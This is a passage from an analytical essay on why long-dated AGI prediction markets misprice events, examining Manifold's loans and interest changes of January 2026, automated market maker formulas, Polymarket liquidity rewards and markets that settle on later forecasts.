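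Manifold gave up the prizes within a year. In March 2025 it told its investors that it was returning to play money and meant to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. The daily loan also came back, though the exact date is unclear. A commenter on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) said they had been taking it every day since about mid-2025. According to users, Manifold had cut the rate from 1.5 to 1 percent by January 6, 2026.

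### What a daily loan does to the wait

At 1 percent a day, the fraction of the stake still locked after t days is 0.99^t, so the trader has 63 percent back after 100 days and 97 percent after a year. The loan carries no interest. When the market settles or she sells, Manifold deducts what she owes from the proceeds, or from her mana balance if the shares are worthless.

Suppose Manifold lent a trader her whole stake on the first day. She pays p for a YES share, gets p back at once and repays p at settlement, when she expects the share to pay q. Her expected gain is q − p, and she keeps the use of her mana until then. She therefore buys whenever q is larger than p, no matter how long the wait is or what she could earn elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to NO, so the no-trade band disappears.

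A gradual loan leaves a remainder. Let g be what one mana grows to in a day in other bets, and T the wait in days. On each day the trader misses a return of g − 1 on the part of her stake that is still locked, along with whatever that return would have grown to by settlement. Adding up the losses gives

K = 1 + (g − 1) × (g^T − 0.99^T) / (g − 0.99)

K replaces R in the formulas for the band. K would equal R if Manifold lent nothing, and 1 if it lent everything on the first day.

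The share of a trader's stake still tied up shrinks by 1 percent a day, and the sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on never exceeds 100. Whether the market settles in two years or twenty, she therefore loses about 100 days' return on her stake, plus whatever that return would have earned by then. If she gives an event ten years away a 5 percent chance and can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, she bets against it once YES costs more than 6.5 cents. The threshold is 35.8 cents without loans or interest, and 9.5 cents with Kalshi's 3.5 percent interest.

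Four percent is probably too low for Manifold, though, because traders' alternative is other mana bets. One active user reported a net worth of 121,000 mana, loans of 126,000 and earnings of about 4,000 a month. That is roughly 20 percent a year on everything invested, including the loans.

| Wait | Return on other bets | No help | 5% interest on positions | 1% daily loan | Whole stake lent on day one |
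|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 13.6% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 20% | 20.8% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 5% |
| 10 years | 10% | 63.4% | 40.3% | 10.9% | 5% |
| 10 years | 20% | 84.7% | 75.0% | 26.6% | 5% |

*YES price above which a trader with a 5 percent belief bets on NO. No fees and no limits on loans.*

Interest works better than a gradual loan for short waits. If a trader's other bets return 10 percent, a 1 percent daily loan beats 5 percent interest only for waits longer than about five and a half months. If they return 5 percent or less, the 5 percent interest removes the band completely, which a gradual loan never does.

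### The case that loans can't do what interest does

In January 2026, a user called brod argued for replacing loans with interest in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*. In the first example, a trader bets 100 mana at even odds on a coin flip that pays out in a week. If the trader discounts future mana by 1 percent a day, the bet loses 6.8 mana in present value. Daily loans reduce the loss to 6.6 mana. Paying interest of 1 percent a day instead would reduce it to 0.07 mana, and a slightly more patient trader would lose nothing.

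The general claim is correct because a gradual loan only changes when payments happen, and the trader always pays the stake before receiving the loans. If the trader discounts the future at all, a fair bet is therefore still slightly worse than no bet. Raising the loan rate to 5 or 10 percent a day doesn't change that, and brod accepts that only lending the whole stake on the first day would.

The example exaggerates the difference, however. Someone who discounts by 1 percent a day would have to be able to turn one mana into 39 within a year, which few people can do for long. Interest of 1 percent a day is also 73 times the rate Manifold later paid. At 5 percent a year, the coin flip would have earned interest with a present value of 0.09 mana, while the loans were worth 0.2. A one-week wait is also unfavourable to loans, because Manifold has lent back only 7 percent of the stake by then.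 Over the ten or twenty years of an AGI question, the remainder that brod objects to is much smaller than the one that 5 percent interest leaves.

*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a reply posted on Manifold, concedes that interest is mostly better at compensating people for the wait. By the arithmetic above, this concedes too much, at least for distant questions and traders with good alternatives. The reply itself explains that interest replaces the return on a safe investment such as a bond, while a good bettor gives up other profitable bets. Daily loans help her because her mana is then tied up only for a fixed time, however distant the outcome.

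brod saw the same difficulty and suggested paying different rates, perhaps 30 percent a year to people with less than 10,000 mana and 3 percent to those with more than a million. Small accounts would then earn enough to make long bets attractive, and large ones wouldn't flood the site with new mana. A real-money exchange that pays interest out of what it earns on collateral couldn't afford this.

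### Loans as a way to keep people trading

Many defenders of the loans care less about how distant events are priced than about users running out of mana. Ziddletwix, a trader with a balance of about two million, argues that interest makes people indifferent between a market that settles soon and one that settles next year. Manifold wants them to bet on both, the argument goes, and for that they need more mana. On this view, small differences in expected return matter little to most users, who avoid long-dated questions because they get no feedback for years and don't know whether the site will still exist.

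The daily loan also gives people a reason to come back. They press a button, receive some mana and place a bet. Manifold gets the mana back later, so loans cost it less than bonuses of the same size. The slow pace also limits risk, because a trader can't borrow everything at once to make one tempting bet.

Interest is expensive by comparison. At 5 percent, Ziddletwix would have received 100,000 mana a year for moving idle mana into safe positions, without making any additional forecast. Manifold has no collateral earning interest in a bank, so it would have to create the mana. Paying the same rate on every holding would mainly reduce the value of rewards and prices fixed in mana. The reason to pay interest is that people buy mana with dollars that could earn a return elsewhere.

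### The changes of January 2026

Manifold changed the rules several times that month. Shortly after the cut to 1 percent, it replaced the free loan with paid loans, which users found too expensive. On January 10, in the post on its new financial system, Manifold introduced 5 percent annual interest on positions and margin loans that traders could take on demand at 0.03 percent a day. Soon afterwards it brought back the free loan, and then it ended the interest.

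| | Free daily loan | Margin loan | Limit on all loans | Limit per market | Interest on positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | 1% of the stake not yet lent | None | None that stopped users from exceeding their net worth | Tied to net worth | None |
| January 10 | None | 0.03% a day | 50% of net worth | 5% of net worth or 25% of the position, whichever was less | 5% a year |
| Days later | 1% of the position's value | 0.03% a day | 100% of net worth | 5% of net worth | 5% a year, then none |
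| By April | 1% to 3% of the position's value | 0.03% a day, subscribers only | 100% to 300% of equity | 5% of equity | None listed |

*The rules for early January and the days after January 10 come partly from users' comments.*

A charge of 0.03 percent a day compounds to 11.6 percent a year. A user complained that Manifold quoted the charge by the day and the interest by the year, which made borrowing look cheap. Manifold put the net cost of a borrowed position at about 5 percent a year, but the charge minus the interest is about 6 percent even without compounding.

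Manifold paid the interest as additional shares. Someone who bet 100 mana on YES at 50 percent and won a year later would receive 210 mana, 200 for her shares and 10 in interest. In the first days, some people couldn't sell positions that had earned interest, and others saw interest amounts that were far too high. One user who had held 614 shares for about six hours was offered 41 more. SG suggested paying interest only at settlement, but a user replied that this would make the interest hard to count on when settlement was far off.

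The scheme also gave people a reason to open markets whose outcome they already knew. Before it began, one user wrote that if Manifold introduced interest, they would immediately open a long-term market called "resolves YES", put almost their whole balance in it and use it as a piggy bank. Manifold paid interest only on ranked markets, those it counts towards its competitions, but it would have been hard to keep near-certain questions out of them. For example, someone could ask whether the S&P 500 stock index will end the year above 1,000, which is a genuine question but a very safe bet.

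Manifold soon ended the interest, saying that users had created more fake markets than it had expected. Kalshi's users couldn't create fake markets, because Kalshi decides which questions to list. Manifold also said that the return of daily loans made the interest less necessary, and that it could attract more users by spending the same amount of new mana elsewhere. Paying the interest in mana every day would have been simpler, but a trader could have pushed up the price of her own shares just before each payment. Paying it in shares prevented this but confused people.

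By about January 20, the margin loans required a monthly subscription of at least 500 mana. People with mana left over could earn much of the fee back through daily and weekly tasks. The active user with 126,000 in loans had no mana left to subscribe until a moderator gave them some.

### Why users objected

In January, long-term traders lost an advantage that the 5 percent interest didn't replace. Under the old loan, a trader could build up borrowed mana only by holding a position for months, and had to repay it when the market settled, so the best way to have a lot of borrowed mana was to hold bets that settled far in the future. Once people could borrow on demand, short bets gave them as much to trade with as long ones. SG replied that the interest was meant to make up for this. But twelve consecutive one-month bets earn the same interest as one year-long bet, so the interest didn't favor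 long bets, and it ended within weeks.

The limit on total loans made the problem worse. A loan against a 2030 question counts toward a trader's limit until 2030, while one against a question that settles next month counts for only a month. This again pushes traders toward markets that settle soon, even though the loans are interest-free. One trader proposed keeping either the total limit with interest or a per-market limit without it. Manifold kept the total limit and dropped the interest.

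Some users were already over the new 50 percent limit when Manifold introduced it. Their old loans stayed free of interest but counted towards the limit. The active user above, whose loans exceeded their net worth at the time, would have had to repay more than half of them before borrowing again. This user had already raised the smallest edge they would bet on from 1.8 to 4 percent. After Manifold doubled the limit, they were still above it and couldn't invest in a three-year market that offered a return of more than 5 percent. A margin loan wouldn't have helped if they had to hold the position for all three years, because the interest would have come to about 33 percent.

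SG said he wanted the changes to bring better accuracy, more activity and more fun, and felt that the site had become a little stale. He found a slow daily drip of mana "boring" and borrowing on demand fun. When a user asked whether he had evidence that Manifold's long-term markets were inaccurate, he answered only that things can always be better.

### Loans larger than the position

A loan can end up larger than the value of the shares it was made against. Suppose a trader buys 2,000 NO shares on an AGI question at 0.50, for 1,000 mana. After 100 days at the old rate, Manifold has lent her 634. If the price of NO then falls to 0.25, her shares are worth 500, and selling them all would leave her owing 134. She may not have that much if she has spent the loan on other bets. She may then keep the shares even after changing her mind about the question, and the price won't reflect her new view.

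This follows from the 2022 decision to lend against the amount invested. Until some time after the January changes, some traders received new daily loans on positions worth less than they owed. *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* proposes taking such loans back at the same daily rate at which Manifold issues new ones. Another user suggested lending against a trader's whole portfolio, so that stronger positions would cover the weak ones.

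Under the rules in force by April, Manifold limits free loans on a position to what the trader paid for it and bases her other borrowing limits on equity, the value of her positions minus her loans. A falling price therefore reduces how much more she can borrow. But Manifold doesn't demand early repayment or force a sale, as a margin lender might in a thin AGI market. Traders can therefore keep their positions, but some accounts go below zero.

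The largest known failure came before these limits. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a user who noticed that prices rarely get close to 100 percent, even for a sure thing. He borrowed heavily from other users and from Manifold to profit from this, then lost the mana on bets on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to escape his debts through a wrong ruling on the Canadian election, and ended up owing about 5 million mana. Much of the borrowing was between users, so the case doesn't cleanly measure the risk of the daily loan. It does show why Manifold introduced limits, even though they restrict how much careful long-term bettors can borrow.

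### How much the limits take away from a large AGI bet

The April rules are more generous to small bets than the old rules were. Manifold now lends 1 percent of the position's full value each day, instead of 1 percent of the part it hadn't yet lent. If the price doesn't move, the trader has the whole stake back after 100 days, and each mana is locked for about 50 days on average.

The limit per market removes most of this benefit for anyone betting a lot. Suppose a trader has equity of 10,000 mana, thinks an event four years away has a 5 percent chance, and earns 10 percent a year on her other bets. If she stakes 500 mana, the loans return all of it, and she will bet on NO once YES is priced above 6.8 percent. If she stakes 2,000, the loans stop after 25 days at 500 mana, and the other 1,500 stay locked for four years. She will then bet on NO only if YES is priced above 29.6 percent, hardly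 better than the 35.1 percent she would need without any loan.

Correcting a big error in a well-funded market takes a large stake, so the per-market loan limit most affects the bets that would correct such errors. A trader can partly avoid the limit by spreading bets across Manifold's "before year X" series, where each year is a separate market with its own limit, but not in a single market such as *AGI When?*.

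A market must also be public and ranked, have more than ten traders and be at least a day old before Manifold lends against positions in it. Popular AGI questions should meet these conditions easily, but traders on a new question, however carefully worded, can't get loans until more than ten people have traded on it.

### AGI and extinction prices under the loan rules

The one-cent gap between Manifold's "before 2038" and "before 2039" questions in the spring of 2025 shows how little a daily loan does to make a very small profit worth pursuing. Without loans, trading on the gap would have been worthwhile only if other bets returned less than about 0.1 percent a year. A 1 percent daily loan would have raised that threshold to about 2.7 percent, which is still well below what active traders seem to earn on Manifold, so the gap could have persisted with or without the loan. It isn't clear whether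 Manifold was offering the daily loan that spring.

The evidence so far is not enough to isolate any effect of the loans on AGI prices, trading volume or the number of traders. Few prices have known dates. In 2024 Manifold withdrew the loans while also cutting the value of mana and adding cash prizes. In January 2026 it changed the daily loan, the limits and the interest within days of each other, on all questions, including those about AGI. Traders were reacting to AI news at the same time. A useful comparison would follow the whole "before year X" series through a single rule change. If cheaper long bets matter, prices for 2040 and beyond should move more than those for the next two years, and trading in those later years' questions should grow more. Manifold makes individual bets available to programmers, so someone could attempt this, but the January changes were too close together to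 separate their effects.

*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* describes a Manifold market that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30 percent, and attributes that price to locked capital. The essay appears to be from 2024 and dates the price to about a year earlier, but gives no link, volume or number of traders.

Nobody can collect on a YES bet on extinction, and a trader who bets on NO loses only if she is dead. If she cares only about mana she can spend, she should therefore treat NO as certain to pay, whatever she believes about AI. For locked capital to explain a YES price of 30 percent, such a trader must have a reason not to bet against it. With six and a half years to wait, 4 percent a year available elsewhere and no loans, she would bet on NO only if YES were above about 22 percent, which would explain most of the price. But Manifold had been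 making loans since 2022, and at the 2 percent daily rate on its old help page she would bet on NO as soon as YES rose above 0.7 percent. With those loans, she would ignore a price of 30 percent only if her other bets returned about 41 percent a year, roughly twice what the active user above earned on invested mana.

Some traders may have done that well, and others may have run into limits or had no mana to spare. Buyers of YES also had motives that interest and loans don't affect. They could hope to sell at a higher price when fear of AI grew, or want a high probability displayed as a warning. A critic of the site claimed in 2024 that a few accounts with more debts than assets were substantially influencing its AI extinction prices. If so, Manifold's loans may have helped distort prices they were meant to make more accurate.

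## Subsidised automated market makers

Interest, netting and loans make a position cheaper to hold, but a trader still needs someone to take the other side of her bet. In Polymarket's AGI contract in June 2026, one of two accounts almost always did. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, explains why thin markets tend to stay thin. Posting an offer that waits a long time for a taker is risky, because news may arrive in the meantime and whoever accepts the offer has probably heard it. In his extreme case, only one person knows anything about an event. The others know they are uninformed and won't bet against her, so the price never reflects her knowledge.

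Informed people also have little reason to bet with each other, since one can win only what the other loses. Sports markets avoid this problem because many people bet for fun. But gamblers prefer contracts that settle soon, and skilled traders won't come without gamblers to bet against, as *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* points out. Both groups therefore have little reason to trade a contract on AGI by 2035.

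A sponsor can get trading started by funding an automated market maker, which the sponsor expects to lose money to informed traders.

### Hanson's logarithmic rule

Hanson's design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, raises the price of YES slightly with every YES share it sells. If traders hold q_Y YES shares and q_N NO shares, the total money in the market is

C = b ln(e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b))

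A market with more outcomes has one such term for each. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of the next YES share is

p = e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which sets the depth of the market. The larger b is, the more shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 1,000. Before anyone trades, C is 1,000 × ln 2, so the sponsor puts in $693 and YES starts at 50 percent. The first traders buy 847 NO shares for $511, which lowers the price of YES to 30 percent. The next trader thinks the true chance is 50 percent. She buys 847 YES shares for $336, or about 40 cents each, which moves the price back to 50 percent. If she is right, the shares are worth $424 on average, so she expects to gain $87.

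She stops buying at 50 percent because the next share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) states the general result that a trader who cares only about her expected profit from the current round moves the price to her own belief.

Moving the price from p₀ to p₁ earns her b ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't, here a gain of $511 or a loss of $336. When several people trade in turn, the prices in between cancel out of their combined profit. If two later traders move the price from 50 to 60 percent and then down to 40, the three together win $288 if the event happens, the same as one person would have won by moving it from 30 to 40. The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on where the price starts and ends.

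The market maker loses most when traders become certain of the right answer. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives this maximum loss as b ln n for a market that opens with equal prices on n outcomes. With b at 1,000, the market maker can lose up to $693 on a yes-or-no market and $3,219 on a market with 25 possible arrival years.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that a sponsor minimises her expected loss by opening the market at her own estimate. If she gives the event a 30 percent chance and opens the market there, she expects to lose at most $611. The actual loss could reach $1,204 if the event happens and $357 if it doesn't.

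The sponsor has to choose b before she knows how many people will trade. If b is too small, tiny trades move the price a lot, and if it is too large, trades barely move the price and she risks a great deal of money. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives this as one reason the rule is awkward in practice, and also notes that extreme prices are expensive to reach. With b at 1,000, a doubter has to spend $1,609 to push YES from 5 percent to 1 percent, and can make a profit of at most $41.

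### Why a larger subsidy leaves the discount in place

The result that traders move the price to their beliefs assumes that they lose nothing by waiting for the payout. If the trader above has to wait five years and could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere (21.7 percent in total), she stops buying when the price reaches 0.50 / 1.217, or 41.1 percent, the lower edge of her no-trade band.

| b | Sponsor's largest loss | Trader spends | Expected gain over savings | Price where she stops |
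|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $693 | $173 | $34 | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | $6,931 | $1,726 | $337 | 41.1% |
| 100,000 | $69,315 | $17,259 | $3,367 | 41.1% |

*The market opened at 50 percent and has fallen to 30. The trader believes 50 percent. Five years to settlement, no interest and no fees.*

Making the subsidy a hundred times larger makes a trader's reward a hundred times larger, but she still stops trading at the same price. The larger subsidy is useful because some people might spend a week studying AI forecasts for $3,367, and nobody will for $34. For this reason, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that the subsidy parameter b should reflect how important the question is.

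The discount makes each point of correction more expensive. With b at 1,000 and no wait, the sponsor would lose an average of $87 to this trader and get a 20-point correction. With the five-year wait, she loses $71 and gets an 11-point correction. More than half of the $71 compensates the trader for returns given up elsewhere.

The opening price also matters more in a distant market. Suppose every trader gives AGI a 10 percent chance and the sponsor opens the market at 50 percent. They push the price down only to 26 percent with five years to go, and only to 39 percent with ten. A reader could easily mistake that 39 percent for a forecast, although it comes mostly from the sponsor's arbitrary starting point.

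Paying interest on stakes reduces the discount. If the exchange paid 3.5 percent on positions, the trader in the table would buy until the price reached about 49 percent. The two measures complement each other, since the subsidy funds a market maker for her to trade with and the interest brings the price close to her belief.

### Manifold's pool formula

Manifold's automated market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares. When someone bets 1 mana on YES, Manifold turns it into one YES and one NO share and adds both to the pool. It then pays out YES shares until the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares is the same as before the bet. In the example in Manifold's *Maniswap*, the pool starts with 3 YES and 2 NO, so the product is 6. The bet raises the pool to 4 YES and 3 NO, and the trader receives 2 YES shares, which leaves 2 YES and 3 NO. The price of YES is the proportion of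 NO shares in the pool, so it rises from 40 to 60 percent.

This version wastes money if a market opens far from 50 percent. To open at 33 percent with 100 mana, the pool can use 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, and the other 50 are left over. Manifold therefore gives yes-or-no markets a weight w, equal to the opening probability. A post by a Manifold user, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), reproduces the formula, where y and n are the YES and NO shares in the pool:

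y^w × n^(1 − w) = constant

price of YES = w n / (w n + (1 − w) y)

With w at one third, the pool can hold all 100 shares of each kind and still open at 33 percent.

Neither formula gives a deeper market at every price. The table compares the cost of moving the price under each formula when the sponsors risk the same amount.

| Move in the price of YES | Logarithmic rule | Manifold's formula |
|---|---|---|
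| 50% to 60% | $223 | $156 |
| 50% to 90% | $1,609 | $1,386 |
| 50% to 99% | $3,912 | $6,203 |

*Both markets open at 50 percent with $693 from the sponsor. No fees.*

*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable, because for a given maximum loss no market maker can offer more depth than another at every price. If an AGI contract has five years to run and traders can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, even those certain of the answer won't push YES below 18 percent or above 82. Any money the sponsor sets aside for prices beyond those limits sits idle until the deadline gets closer. This favours the logarithmic rule, at least early on.

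*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) compares formulas by how fast the sponsor loses money to better-informed traders, relative to the value left in the pool. Under Manifold's formula with w at one half, the sponsor loses at the same relative rate at every price if evidence arrives as many small, independent clues, which may be a fair description of how people learn about AI progress. If the answer depends on a running score, such as the margin in a football match, the sponsor loses much faster near 0 and 100 percent under the same formula.

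The model assumes that prices move smoothly and that interest rates are zero. But an announcement by OpenAI would move the price in one jump, and assuming zero interest rates leaves out the forgone interest that distorts long-dated markets.

### Subsidies that grow, shrink or come in instalments

A sponsor who doesn't know how popular a market will be can let its depth grow with trading by making b a fixed fraction of the shares that traders hold. She then needs only a small deposit to start, but the prices of YES and NO add up to more than a dollar. If b is 5 percent of all shares and traders hold equal numbers of YES and NO, each costs 53.5 cents. The extra 3.5 cents pay for the added depth. They also widen the no-trade band, because anyone whose belief is between 46.5 and 53.5 percent would have no reason to trade even if there were no wait for the payout. This design does little for an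 AGI market that nobody trades in, because the market stays shallow until people start trading.

According to the post on excess shares, Manifold used to deepen its markets more simply, by adding mana for every new trader. That cost Manifold more but kept prices adding up to one.

Moallemi and colleagues show how a sponsor could instead withdraw money on a schedule. In their example, she has $10,000 for a ten-year market and is willing to lose a quarter of it on average. To lose money at a steady rate, she starts with $5,000 in the pool and, if the price stays the same, has about $3,500 there after five years. To take more of the loss early, she starts with all $10,000 in the pool and has about $3,100 there by then. The early plan gives traders a deeper market at the start, when the forecast is most useful, and frees her money sooner.

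However, early traders also wait longest to be paid. A trader who believes the probability is 50 percent stops buying at 34 percent when ten years remain, but continues to 48 percent when one year remains. The same subsidy therefore buys a less accurate price early on. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* gives another reason to reduce b over time, which is that the sponsor gets important information for free once it becomes public.

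She could also pay in instalments. Adding b = 1,000 to an existing market is like opening a second market maker at the current price. If that price is 50 percent, she could lose up to $693. At 90 percent, her expected loss is at most $325, because less uncertainty remains. Instalments also limit what she loses if the platform closes.

Manifold doesn't let sponsors withdraw a subsidy from a market, because people used to subsidise a market, bet in it and then take the subsidy back, which inflated their recorded profits. It also adds each subsidy slowly and at random times.

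Late subsidies work badly in multiple-choice markets, the type that Manifold uses for arrival years. The weight in these markets is fixed at one half, so adding a subsidy when the answers have unequal probabilities leaves surplus shares, which Manifold destroys. In the post's example, three answers stand at 80, 10 and 10 percent, and adding 1,000 mana raises the value of the pool by only 377. The rest is lost when 778 surplus YES shares are destroyed. An AGI market in which a few years have most of the probability would lose part of a late subsidy in the same way. According to the post, if such a market settles while Manifold is still adding a subsidy, the remainder is also lost. This was the situation in October 2025.

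### The sponsor's own locked money

The sponsor also has to lock up her money, because the market maker must be able to pay every winner. With b at 1,000, she locks up $693, the most she could lose to traders. At 4 percent, that money would have earned $150 elsewhere over five years and $333 over ten. She gives up this return even if nobody trades, and after about eighteen years it exceeds $693.

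If the exchange paid the sponsor 3.5 percent interest on her deposit, her ten-year cost would fall from $333 to about $48, so interest helps her as much as it helps the traders. Withdrawing money on a schedule would also help, but Manifold bans withdrawals.

### Polymarket's rewards for standing offers

Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book, which *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as the natural course. A subsidised market maker is worth its cost while traders are scarce, but once enough arrive they can quote prices to each other. Polymarket's AGI contract also trades through the order book, although it still has few traders.

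The rewards for standing offers are separate from the 4 percent that Polymarket pays on some positions. According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each share on offer scores

((v − s) / v)²

where s is the offer's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that counts. If v is 3 cents, an offer one cent away scores 0.44 points a share and an offer two cents away scores 0.11. Polymarket adds up the points separately for each side of the market and counts the lower total. Between 10 and 90 percent, a trader with offers on only one side can still get a third of her points. Below 10 and above 90, she gets nothing unless she quotes both sides.

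Polymarket compares traders' scores once a minute, at a random moment, and each night it divides each market's reward in proportion to those scores. If the AGI contract fell a few percentage points from its June price of 12 percent, anyone quoting only one side of the market would lose their reward.

The sponsor of an automated market maker loses money to traders who turn out to be right. A sponsor can instead pay people a fixed daily reward for posting offers, whether or not anyone trades. Those people then bear the risk of trading with someone who has inside information, such as an OpenAI employee. They also lock up their own money when someone takes their offer, so the reward on a contract that settles far in the future has to compensate them for the wait.

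A reward needs no large deposit, and its sponsor can stop at any time, but paying $5 a day for four years would cost $7,300. A logarithmic market maker that can lose at most $7,300 has a liquidity parameter, b, of about 10,500, and a trader would have to spend more than $3,500 to move its price from 30 to 50 percent. The market maker's sponsor would have to put up all the money at the start, but she would get some of it back unless traders ended up certain of the right answer.

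### Subsidies given to AGI markets

Real-money subsidies for AI questions have been small. The LessWrong post *Proposal: Liquid Prediction Markets for AI Forecasting*, written before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, counted about 25 AI markets on Polymarket, all with low rewards and little liquidity. The market on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad paid $5 a day in rewards, and its order book was thin. Polymarket was spending an average of $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, and individual markets got from $1 to $5,000.

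The author talked to a member of Polymarket's team about letting outsiders pay for higher rewards on AI questions. Polymarket's records now list "sponsored" rewards separately from its own, so it has apparently built a way to do this. Its documentation gives no amounts for AGI contracts, though anyone can look up a market's current rate. The two busy accounts in the AGI contract may have been collecting rewards or trading for ordinary profit.

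Polymarket has a reason to spend its money on short markets instead of its AGI contract, since short markets bring back the same traders and money many times a day. In an August programme, it set aside up to $1 million for crypto markets that settle within hours: $550,000 for five-minute markets, $350,000 for fifteen-minute ones and $100,000 for four-hour ones. By June 2026, a reward of $5 a day on the AGI contract would have cost Polymarket about $1,090, while the contract had earned it $71 in fees.

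Manifold's AGI markets all have some subsidy. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes early rules under which the 100-mana fee for creating a market went into its pool. The site's best-funded known AGI market is *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for the clock on Manifold's AI page. Manifold's figures for this market in March 2026 appeared to show about 1,100 traders, a pool of 30,000 mana and a volume of 1.1 million mana. A month later, *Will we get AGI before 2029?* showed 249 traders, a pool of 1,000 mana and a volume of 94,000 mana.

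Some of that gap probably comes from the clock, which draws people to only one of the markets, and a popular market also attracts subsidies. The pool didn't visibly bring in new people either. In the eleven months after April 2025, volume grew by roughly 130,000 mana from 970,000, while the number of traders displayed on Manifold stayed at about 1,100.

If the smaller pool does hold 1,000 mana, someone could move its price from 29 to 20 percent with a little over 400 mana, less than half of what Manifold gives each new user for free. At that size, the displayed probability may reflect the view of whoever bet last.

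The forecast was unstable even with the larger pool. The average arrival year in *AGI When?* went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2036 in March 2026, then to 2046 by May 2026, with less than 100,000 mana of trading during the last jump. If the average is 2046 and the market's last year is 2049, the chance of arrival before 2029 can be at most about one in six, but the separate question on 2029 was at 29 percent in April. The two questions define AGI differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a shift of ten years in two months. Manifold gives each answer in a multiple-choice market its own pool, so the 30,000 mana is spread thinly over the years.

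No sponsor has yet raised the subsidy of an AGI market on a known date, with the number of traders and the spreads recorded before and after, so no one has measured the effect of the subsidy alone. The closest planned effort is described in *Well-Capitalized Prediction Markets for Measuring AI's Economic Impacts*, in which the economists Fradkin and Karger propose subsidising markets on AI's economic effects rather than on when AGI arrives. The first risk they list is failing to raise enough money for the subsidies. A sponsor pays for a forecast that everyone else can read for free, so each potential sponsor has reason to wait for another to pay.

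## Markets that settle on a later forecast

A subsidised market maker gives a trader someone to bet against, but she still waits years for her payout. An exchange can shorten the wait by settling on a forecast. Suppose it lists a contract on whether AGI will arrive before 2030, and the contract settles in a year. If AGI has arrived by then, YES pays a dollar. If not, the payout depends on the probability that a chosen market or forecasting site then gives to AGI before 2030. At 55 percent, YES pays 55 cents and NO pays 45. The exchange then opens another one-year contract on the same question, and repeats this until AGI arrives or the deadline passes.

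*Iterative Prediction Markets*, a blog post, proposes a ladder of markets in which each year's market forecasts the next year's. Its example is a market on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. With NO at 90 percent and six and a half years to go, a trader who correctly bets NO earns about 1.5 percent a year. The post suggests that software could open a new round every 30 days.

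The design also lets traders who bet on AGI collect their money when the forecast rises, while the world is still ordinary enough for money to be useful. The platform only has to stay in business until the next settlement. The design doesn't fix the vague definition of AGI, because each forecaster can interpret the term differently.

### Why a later forecast can stand in for the outcome

By August 2025, 1,674 people had answered the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus, a site where people forecast without staking money. "Weakly general" means roughly that one system can pass a fixed set of tests, including one on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The forecasters' combined prediction gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between these points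 gives about 72 percent by the end of 2029.

The same crowd's curve gave about a 36 percent chance that the system would arrive by late July 2026. If it had arrived by then, the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 would be 100 percent. Otherwise, the crowd should rule out the dates that have passed, which lowers that probability to about 56 percent. The average of the two cases, weighted by their chances, is again 72 percent. A share that pays the later forecast is therefore worth the same, on average, as a share that pays if the system arrives by the end of 2029.

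According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), a trader's expectation of a later forecast equals her own probability today whenever the later forecaster learns what the trader knows and updates correctly. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The contract has to pay an amount proportional to the later forecast's probability. A commenter on *Iterative Prediction Markets* wondered whether each market would settle YES if the next one stood above 50 percent, and pointed out that a market on rolling a six would then show zero until the roll. An AGI contract would have the same problem. With the forecast at 40 percent, a contract that pays $1 if the next forecast is above 50 percent is worth nothing if the forecast will move to either 35 or 45 percent, but 50 cents if it will move to either 20 or 60 percent.

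The condition also assumes that the later forecaster will come to agree with the trader. The trader from the first example, who thinks YES is worth 0.60 when it costs 0.50, may simply disagree with everyone else. If the forecast she is betting on also stands at 50 percent now, it has to reach 52 percent within a year for her to match a savings account paying 4 percent. Unless the crowd closes at least a fifth of its gap with her by then, she does better with the savings account, even if she is right about AGI. A trader with new evidence can expect the forecast to move that far, but one who has held an unpopular view for years can't.

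### Why a median date doesn't work

Settling a contract on Metaculus's headline figure, the median arrival date, is problematic because a median is not a martingale, even if the crowd is perfectly calibrated.

The August 2025 curve has a median of April 2027. If the system hasn't arrived by late July 2026, the median of the remaining curve is around the middle of 2029. If it has, the date is fixed around the turn of 2026. The probability-weighted average of these two dates is early 2028, almost a year later than the original median. A trader who fully agreed with the crowd's forecast could therefore have bet that the median would move later and expected to profit.

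The median did move later, and it kept about the same distance from the present.

| When | Median date for weakly general AI | Months still to go |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 |

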